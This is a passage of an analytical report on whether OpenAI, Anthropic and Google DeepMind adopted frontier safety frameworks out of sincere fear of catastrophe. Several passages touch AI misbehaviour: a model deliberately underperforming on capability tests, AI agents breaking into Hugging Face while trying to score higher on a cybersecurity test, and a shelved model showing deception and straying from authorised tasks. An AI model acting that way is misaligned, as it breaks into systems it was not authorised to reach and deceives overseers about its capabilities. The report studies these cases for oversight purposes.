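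OpenAI continued to cite the merge-and-assist clause in public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", which Farrow and Marantz took to be arguably the point at which OpenAI might have to stop competing, but the company did not stop. The new principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 omit the promise (Euronews, 2026). The company came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about combining the two companies (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). Those talks arose from a leadership dispute, and neither company was then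 close to meeting the clause's trigger.

### Brockman's notes and Musk v. Altman

Brockman's notes are the strongest evidence that money mattered. In 2017 the founders realised that building AGI would take far more computing power than a nonprofit could easily afford. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors when Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. They negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company, and he asked for majority ownership and initial control. In September, according to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics".

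The notes are very different from the email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Nine minutes later, Musk ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

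Brockman's question about $1 billion fits the email better than it first appears, since he had admitted the motive to the people it affected. The email is also good evidence of belief, because its writers risked losing their main donor by raising their concern, and did lose him for a time. But they feared that one man would control AGI, whether their donor or Demis Hassabis at DeepMind, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for that danger.

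A later and more damaging note dates from November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* took the wording from the judge's ruling. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* omits the "if" and reports that Brockman called the commitment a lie outright. But he also wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him", a line that Local News Matters quoted from the trial. In January 2018 he still told Musk, in the email about the moral high ground, that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. The notes don't cast doubt on Brockman's fear of AI. They do show that he could give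 Musk assurances he privately doubted, so private emails are not always candid.

OpenAI objects to this use of the notes. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), it accused Musk of cherry-picking snippets that tell a very different story in context, and said that he had wanted a for-profit himself. Evidence supports the second claim. OpenAI (2024) published the registration of a public benefit corporation that Musk had set up on 15 September 2017 as the new form for OpenAI. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

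Musk had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI broke their commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, she wrote that the notes "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". Her ruling meant only that a jury could reasonably read them that way. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

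The jury therefore never ruled on whether anyone broke a promise, or why. Even a verdict for Musk would not have settled whether the founders sincerely believed in extreme risk, because the case was about a charity's money. Brockman could have deceived a donor about corporate structure and still believed that AI might kill everyone.

Another episode from 2017 fits the explanation that labs act on safety to keep their staff. Brockman had the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. According to the Journal, he meant the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. The New Yorker reported that executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about leaving. Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI,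 thought Altman was more concerned about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious. If Hedley is right, the employees' fear changed what OpenAI did.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

No lawsuit has made the DeepMind founders' correspondence public, so the best evidence of their private views is what they asked Google for. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, they asked for an ethics board. The 1843 article on DeepMind and Google reported that the two companies also signed an agreement giving this board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created it. That is much stronger than the arrangement Hassabis described to the press in 2016. If 1843's account is right, DeepMind's leaders asked for more in private than they disclosed, whereas a company using danger as publicity would have advertised the agreement.

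DeepMind's founders later wanted more independence than the board gave them. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, and that Google had called off the talks. One idea was a legal form common among nonprofits, because the founders thought a single company should not control such powerful AI.

Managers of acquired companies often want autonomy, and a separate structure would have given Hassabis and his colleagues more power as well as more safety. Hassabis and Legg also stayed at Google after the talks failed. Even so, the founders pressed for years, without the public knowing, for something with no obvious commercial value to Google. By 2024 they had lost their bid for legal independence, which may also help explain why DeepMind published its framework last.

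### Anthropic's legal structure

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. According to the Journal, Amodei wrote a long memo in his last weeks there that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by selling products. A public-good company would research safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is valuable evidence because he wrote it before he had a company to promote, although it would also have appealed to the colleagues he was about to take with him.

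The legal structure he and his co-founders chose allows such a mix but does not enforce it. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit, which is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore refuse a profitable but dangerous project with less fear of their investors. But only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the stock between them.

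Public benefit status is also poor evidence of motive. Musk registered a public benefit corporation for OpenAI in the same month he was demanding control of it, and OpenAI became one in October 2025.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. Anthropic said in September 2023, the month it published its RSP, that the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and eventually a majority. The company must also notify them before certain major actions. The trustees cannot halt a model's training or block its release themselves, but the directors they elect might. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors gave up much of their control but kept a way to recover it.

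Such powers may have little effect in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable test in public. Anthropic's founders voluntarily gave up some control, which fits sincere belief, though the structure also helped the company look more trustworthy than OpenAI, which they had left.

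Anthropic's leaders know this is commercially useful. According to the Journal, staff refer internally to a brand strategy that presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book about OpenAI, that Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation far more seriously than Altman did, and that Anthropic emphasised this difference as it built its reputation. The Journal also traces the split to quarrels over power and credit. Amodei was angry, for example, that nobody had told him Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama.

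Yet in early 2016, before he stood to make money from any of this, Amodei argued for telling the public less about AI. At the San Francisco house Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and Holden Karnofsky, Brockman told the two men that AI's makers ought to inform all Americans about what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that they did not want the public to know. Someone who planned to sell products by frightening people would have taken Brockman's side.

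The Journal's reporters reconstructed this scene a decade later from interviews with people who have since taken sides, whereas the evidence about OpenAI's founders comes from what they wrote in 2015 and 2017. Anthropic's early record may look cleaner only because outsiders haven't read its founders' emails. OpenAI's record is also incomplete, because its founders kept some discussions out of email. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and computer hardware with Musk in person because he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

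## Who drafted the frameworks, when, and what they cover

### Anthropic and METR

The idea behind the frameworks came from a circle of people who had worried about AI since the 2010s. In late 2022, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, one of his co-authors on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", discussed whether labs should stop scaling their models at some fixed point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that someone would later have to lift seemed odd to them, so they moved to a series of thresholds, with tests at each one and stricter safeguards beyond it. Amodei gave this account in a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, which the company released in December 2024.

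They also thought the plan would fare better if Anthropic did not design it, because other companies would be reluctant to adopt a rival's policy. Christiano, who ran a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, worked out the details. The center's testing team later became METR, which explained the idea to the public in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In that post, the team credited Christiano with much of its content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

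METR had close ties to Anthropic. It had helped the company write its policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024), and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023 and METR published its post a week later, although Amodei remembered Christiano's announcement coming first. Because of these ties, the arrangement doesn't show that anyone independent of Anthropic wanted the policy, but it does show that its authors wanted rivals to copy it, which would be strange if they had meant it mainly as a selling point.

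In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, a speech from November 2023, Amodei said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, written several drafts from scratch, and devised the system of AI Safety Levels. That is a modest but real commitment for the chief executive of a young company. Another co-founder spent half their time on it over the same period. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic six days after the RSP came out, which is also consistent with a commercial motive, but a promise to stop training models if safeguards fall behind is an odd thing to offer an investor.

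Amodei said the reason was that nobody could predict which dangerous skills a new model would have. Available computing power was growing about eightfold a year, he said, and models were improving at a fairly steady rate overall, but a particular ability, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, might appear at any point. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously sprouting a rocket boost. Someone who fears that will want to test at regular intervals as computing power grows and decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result. The RSP includes both, so here at least the text follows closely from the belief.

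Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the RSP, has since described three goals he had in 2023. The first was to put pressure on the company, since a lab that has publicly called a model with a certain ability unsafe to train without certain safeguards will work hard to get them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to create a testbed for regulation, since legislators can more easily require what companies already do. He hoped that voluntary practices would become a legal minimum if politicians wanted strict rules, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if politicians did not. The third was to build shared knowledge of the risks, so that developers and governments could tell when models were becoming dangerous.

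He wrote this in February 2026, while defending Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, and added that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. That last claim deserves some caution, because METR's 2023 post listed readiness to pause among the main components of a good policy. The post supports his account of the first two goals. METR wrote that a developer would have to succeed at protective measures to keep scaling, and that companies' experience would help governments write rules based on tests.

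The drafters' own account includes both fear of catastrophe and a wish to shape the law. Amodei told the summit that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". METR's post contains a similar disclaimer, which METR edited a month after publication because readers worried that it was offering voluntary policies in place of laws. The drafters would hardly have invited legislators to copy the document if they had wanted only to prevent legislation. But a company that writes the prototype may end up with a law that it already obeys and its rivals don't. When California considered such a law, SB 1047, in 2024, Anthropic asked for substantial changes before giving it lukewarm support.

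METR also meant the scheme to win over people who thought it was too early to worry, and Anthropic used it that way. The co-founder responsible for Anthropic's computing power said in the filmed conversation that the RSP helped with outside partners who expected slow progress, since he could tell them that extreme safety measures would wait until models became much more capable. People who feared extreme risk had good reason to write a policy this way, because they needed the consent of people who did not share their fear. But delaying the measures also meant that the promise required little of anybody in 2023.

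### OpenAI

OpenAI gave the job of drafting its framework to a newcomer, Aleksander Madry, who according to Verdict had directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning before he came to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team. The company announced the team on 26 October 2023, six days before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI presented the announcement as part of its contribution to the summit and asked the team to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which soon became the Preparedness Framework. In a longer update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) said it would not call the document a responsible scaling policy because models could become much more capable without any great increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. OpenAI's drafters evidently knew the METR and Anthropic version.

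Madry gave his own reasons in a talk to safety researchers that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI already had a team that dealt with people abusing its current products, and another, called Superalignment, that worked on "bad AIs doing bad things to people". His own team covered the remaining case, bad people doing bad things with AI. He wanted it to cover "merely catastrophic" risks as well as existential ones. He repeatedly stressed measurement. Frightening scenarios were useful for widening the search, he said, but his team eventually had to be able to say whether a risk was real, and needed very good grounds before saying it was not real yet.

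Three days earlier, Mądry had told a US Senate forum much the same thing. In his written *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he said he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to data. He also described the work as another way to meet the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other labs had made to the White House in July. When the framework appeared on 18 December, he told Axios (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023) that he hoped every company would do some form of this, and that it could also be a model for regulation.

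Madry sounds more like a scientist irritated by a lack of data than like the Altman of 2015, who wrote about the end of humanity. But he said the whole company had helped shape the text, and OpenAI was recruiting among people with older fears about AI. A colleague posted a notice, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, on a forum for effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, seeking excellent people who "really get AGI risk". The team was still small in December, when Axios counted four people on it, including Madry.

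OpenAI launched the framework a month after its board had fired and then reinstated Altman, and the framework let the board overrule the chief executive's decisions about risky models. Axios reported that OpenAI was trying to improve its governance after the crisis. The crisis may have affected the clause on the board's power, or how prominently OpenAI presented it, but it can't explain why OpenAI produced a framework at all, because the company had promised one three weeks before the firing.

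### Google DeepMind

Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe wrote Google DeepMind's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Dragan was a robotics professor at Berkeley who had come to lead the lab's safety research, King ran its work on responsibility, and Dafoe had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Of the three, Dafoe is the closest to the people who had long worried about AI. They gave a brief, mild reason for the framework, writing that as AI advanced, its breakthroughs "may eventually come with new risks beyond those posed by present-day models" (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

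Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before a second summit opened in Seoul. A footnote acknowledged the framework's precedents, citing a British government paper on safety processes, the METR post, Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's framework. One outside observer, in the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, found the document disappointingly thin and hoped that the lab had rushed to get something out before the summit. This explanation was a reasonable guess.

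Google DeepMind's framework was more specific about testing than about its motive. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the lab would retest a model after every sixfold increase in the computing power used to train it, or after three months of fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The tests would also give warning before a model reached a dangerous level, in case it got there between rounds.

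Google DeepMind (2025) named five people who drafted the February 2025 update and nine who led the work, including Demis Hassabis. Shane Legg, whose fear of AI is the oldest on record in the industry, is not among the fourteen. He may still have had considerable influence, since he heads the lab's internal council on AGI safety. But there is no sign that a founder wrote drafts himself, as Amodei did, and nothing in the launch material connects the framework to what Legg wrote in 2008 or 2011.

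### Why the frameworks appeared in 2023

The founders' beliefs date from 2008 to 2016, so belief alone cannot explain why the labs published when they did.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in March 2023, six months before any lab published a framework. According to OpenAI's summit update, outside specialists checked whether the model could help someone obtain or build weapons of mass destruction. They found that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself, but that it saved several hours on some research compared with a search engine. Other specialists tested its hacking skills, and the Alignment Research Center found that early versions could not copy themselves and gather resources. Such testing may have begun earlier. In the comments under *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of annotated excerpts from the co-founders' film, one person who had helped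 start it dated it to the summer of 2022 at all three leading companies, and another recalled a colleague proposing it that April.

Those dates are recollections, but if they are right, the labs were looking for catastrophic abilities before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. At that time they had no excited customers to impress and few politicians to placate. Amodei's talk with Christiano, dated only to "late 2022", could have happened before or after the launch.

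Testing did not amount to publishing a policy, though, and most of what changed between the summer of 2022 and September 2023 was outside the labs. One of Anthropic's co-founders remembered going with Amodei to the White House in 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told them, in his paraphrase, "We've got our eye on you guys." The voluntary commitments followed in July. Britain, which had announced its summit in June, asked the leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including one it called responsible capability scaling. Anthropic replied in a letter of 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).

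It is unclear how much the British request mattered to Anthropic. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the part of Anthropic's reply that deals with the RSP, first welcomes the government's support for such policies. It then says that Anthropic agrees they are key to managing the risks and would like every leading developer to adopt one, and that "This motivated the publication" of the RSP. "This" could mean the government's encouragement or Anthropic's own conviction, and a company writing to a government has some reason to leave that vague. If Amodei's three months of drafting ran up to publication, they began at about the time Britain announced the summit, but the idea was already at least half a year old.

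Official interest was also tied to the believers. Christiano joined the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce in September 2023. METR had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling, and could already cite in its post a speech on the subject by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator. So when the government asked for a responsible scaling policy, it was partly asking for something that frightened researchers had invented and promoted.

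The summits explain the timing well. Anthropic published six weeks before Bletchley, OpenAI promised its framework six days before Bletchley, and Google DeepMind published four days before Seoul. A summit can make a company finish and publish a document, but it can't make a chief executive start drafting one from scratch with a worked-out system of levels. The frameworks' content probably came from fear of extreme risk, their urgency from better models, and their deadlines from governments. The deadline probably mattered more for Google DeepMind, whose framework came last and cited the others.

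### Companies without worried founders

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement issued at the end of the Bletchley summit, lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI among those present. Several companies had already answered the British request by publishing something on responsible capability scaling. The Federation of American Scientists counted Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI and DeepMind among them. The full frameworks followed after sixteen companies signed commitments in Seoul, and most came from companies that were not founded to prevent a disaster.

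The frameworks' contents count against the hypothesis more than their existence does. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that eight set conditions for halting a model's development. The eight include those of Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not that of xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had earlier helped found OpenAI because he feared AI. If a founder's fear produced strict rules, one would expect the reverse. The count is crude, since a condition for halting can be too vague to mean much, but it suggests that leaders' fear of AI is a poor predictor of what their companies will promise.

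We can learn little from the later frameworks, however, about where the idea came from. Without Christiano, Karnofsky and Amodei, the British government might still have asked companies for safety policies in 2023, and companies would have sent something. But those policies probably would not have set capability thresholds for biological weapons and escaping AI, each with its own safeguards. Sincere belief in extreme risk holds up as an explanation of how the frameworks began, particularly Anthropic's, but not of why companies in general have them.

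### The harms the frameworks track

The subjects have changed since the first versions.

| Lab | First version | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misuse for weapons of mass destruction; models acting autonomously against their designers' intent | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | Persuasion; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
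| Google DeepMind | Autonomy; biosecurity; cyberattacks; machine-learning research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |

The first column for Google DeepMind comes from Google DeepMind (2024) and the last column from METR's comparison. Misalignment here means the risk that a model works against human control. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a risk to watch, without a firm threshold, and rewrote the whole policy two months later.

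The table doesn't include discrimination, fraud, false statements about real people, or self-harm after chatbot conversations. The labs are open about this. Madry told the Senate forum that OpenAI handled bias and false answers through other work. The Federation of American Scientists treated the restriction to catastrophe as part of the design but called it an important limitation.

Persuasion is the subject closest to what chatbots already do to their users, and the three labs have each treated it differently. OpenAI tracked it from the start. In late 2023 the company offered prizes for ideas about catastrophic misuse and received hundreds of entries. About 70% of them stressed its models' power to persuade, for instance by radicalising people online or swaying politics. OpenAI replied that it was studying the matter. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying the risk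 did not meet the new version's criteria for severe harm. It said it would instead use other means, such as limiting political campaigning with its tools and investigating covert influence operations.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition put its research on AI manipulation into practice. In the version of its RSP then in force, Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models but considered it "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

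OpenAI's decision is consistent with its definition of severe harm, which persuading people one at a time would rarely meet. It also freed the company from a formal duty to test for and act on a harm its products could plausibly already cause. Either motive would have led to the same edit. Google DeepMind's addition doesn't bring present harm into the framework, because the threshold still requires severe harm on a large scale. If fear of catastrophe determined what the frameworks cover, the three labs should at least have agreed on whether to include mass manipulation.

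Companies less worried about extreme risk wrote frameworks that include more ordinary harms. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. Customers and regulators already complain about these harms, so a company writing a safety policy for commercial reasons would naturally think of them first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind thought first of pandemics and AI escaping human control, which some of their founders had feared for years. This is some of the better evidence in the frameworks themselves that the belief was sincere, but it is weaker because Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, whose founders had no such history, later wrote similar lists.

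### MIRI's criticism

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where people have feared AI for longer than at any lab, think the frameworks are far too weak for the danger they describe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five of them in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), writing in their own names. They compared a lab to someone walking into a minefield, who must avoid the mines he can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones he can't detect. In their view, the frameworks attempted the first, made a few token efforts at the second, and hardly addressed the third, because each lab listed the dangers it could foresee and guarded against those.

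Much of their complaint is about tests. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because users may later find a better way to draw the ability out, or a capable model may deliberately underperform. Yet several frameworks treat a result below the threshold as if the danger were absent. The three authors wanted each lab to estimate the total risk it was creating, how reliable its safeguards were, how often its tests would miss something, and how much remaining risk it would accept, and to explain how it reached those figures. They argued that builders of nuclear plants and spacecraft do more of this, even though the dangers they face fall short of human extinction. The Federation of American Scientists thought the frameworks worth having and even called their commitments costly signals, but it had also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had declared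 how much risk it would tolerate.

They criticized Anthropic most harshly because its awareness of catastrophic risk made the gaps in its policy more disappointing, whereas a lab that thought the danger negligible could at least give that as its reason. They suspected that an honest estimate of the risk would scare off investors and lead politicians to ask whether the labs should exist. But they admitted they could only guess how much was calculation and how much was honest mistake, habit or motivated reasoning.

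The drafters have replied by conceding some limits and defending the approach. Amodei told the Bletchley audience that the RSP was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. In the co-founders' conversation he argued against excessive caution, saying that a building whose fire alarm goes off every week is unsafe because nobody will leave when there is a fire. Karnofsky thinks that a policy should get as much safety as it can for the commercial burden it imposes, since people obey the letter of an unreasonable rule and come to resent safety in general. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered those who wanted an outright halt. He argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer, while RSPs were a concrete first step that needed public support to survive. In the October 2023 version of its post, METR wrote that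 it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Much of this dispute is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely outcome if anybody builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so hardly any framework that lets a lab keep building could be strict enough for them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, called safety "a solvable problem", though a very hard one. Someone who believes that, and expects rivals to keep building regardless, can sincerely write a rule that lets his own company continue. Loose rules are therefore weak evidence that the drafters did not fear catastrophe, and better evidence that they did not think stopping on their own would prevent it.

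The missing estimates are harder to excuse on these grounds, because publishing an estimate of the remaining risk would not have stopped Anthropic from training models or given a rival an advantage unless the figure was alarming. The new RSP partly addresses the criticism. When Anthropic announced it, the company promised a report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models, with outside experts reviewing the report in certain circumstances.

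## What the labs gave up for safety

People who expect a catastrophe should accept losses to prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models, citing safety, and Anthropic has also lost government business. But a reputation for caution is worth money, so these losses are weaker evidence of belief if the companies expected to gain from it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company C and earns it R through a better reputation with customers, recruits, investors or regulators. Leaders who care only about the business will take the measure when R is greater than C. Leaders who fear a catastrophe also count B, the value they place on making it less likely, and will take the measure when R + B is greater than C. If R is greater than C, both kinds of leader will take the measure, so taking it doesn't show whether they fear a catastrophe. It is evidence of that fear only when C is greater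 than R. Here C and R are the amounts the leaders expected when they decided, which may differ from the actual amounts.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic on the theory that safety can bring a company large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, and he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Someone who sincerely fears extreme risk has good reason to want safety to benefit the company, since rivals copy what succeeds. But the more Anthropic benefits from its caution, the weaker that caution is as evidence of what its founders fear.

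### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023 and explained that month that it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that Claude was by then closer to what the public could already use. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot, and nobody can say how much money that chance was worth.

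When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, hardly anyone outside the company knew the model existed, so the decision could not win customers or favor with governments. It also came more than a year before the RSP and before governments were pressing the labs for safety policies. But Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little. Before ChatGPT nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, and a young company might have struggled to serve millions of users. Anthropic described the decision publicly as it launched Claude, when it had an obvious reason to say it could have released a chatbot before OpenAI. Even so, the decision is better evidence of belief than most of what followed, because it did almost nothing for Anthropic's reputation at the time.

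### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the RSP, has described the work involved. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. They also had to get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Much of this fell to busy people with other priorities who did not all agree about the danger.

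Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He also worries that one prominent security measure, a limit on how much data could leave the company's network, drew effort away from duller but useful work.

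The safeguards can be read as self-interested because they did little commercial harm. The release went ahead, the filters covered a narrow set of topics, and customers may prefer a supplier that guards against theft. But the safeguards mostly took staff time, and work that outsiders cannot see does little for a company's reputation. The episode also counts against the idea that the labs promised only what was easy. A rule that required almost nothing in 2023 required substantial work two years later, although Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, before the next thresholds could require far more.

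### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where it had worked since June 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

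In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The Pentagon confirmed by letter on 4 March that it had designated the company a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But the government had relied on two separate legal powers, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold its use of the other power. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

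The $200 million contract itself was a small loss by 2026. Press reports collected in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*, on the filing Anthropic made before selling shares put its revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of that year. The contract was worth 1.2% of that, or a little over two days' revenue. Even this overstates the loss if the Pentagon would have spread the payments over several years. The contract would have mattered much more a year earlier, when it equaled a sixth of Anthropic's $1.2 billion revenue for the first half of 2025.

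Anthropic's leaders could not be sure in February that they would lose so little. Hegseth had implied that anyone who did business with the military might have to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the military's suppliers include some of the largest companies in America. If the threat had driven away customers who provided a tenth of first-half revenue, Anthropic would have lost $1.6 billion in six months, eight times the value of the contract. Under that threat, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses. It was already telling customers that the vast majority of them would be unaffected, but it could not be sure the Pentagon would agree. After the letter arrived, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter's language matched the company's view, since the letter applied only to customers'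 direct work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the refusal. It already marketed itself as safer than its rivals, and had run a Super Bowl campaign mocking OpenAI for putting advertisements in its chatbot. During the dispute, Altman announced that OpenAI had won a deal for classified work, which To Vima describes as his response to the fight. People who disliked military AI could now see a difference between the two companies. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on their goodwill to outweigh a hostile administration, and it later warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

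This dispute is the case where the expected cost most plausibly exceeded the expected return. It is less direct evidence of belief in catastrophic risk, because neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons is a threshold in the RSP, and Anthropic had no objection to military work as such. Amodei's willingness to risk a great deal of money for a principle makes it easier to believe he means what he writes about extreme risk, but someone with no fear of extinction could have refused on the same grounds.

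In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). That was expensive, but Anthropic did not choose it, so it is not evidence of the company's motives.

### Delays in the second half of 2026

OpenAI stopped work twice within a few months. The first time, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any well-run company would stop after an accident like that, if only for legal reasons.

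Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the October launch while its rivals were selling new models, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

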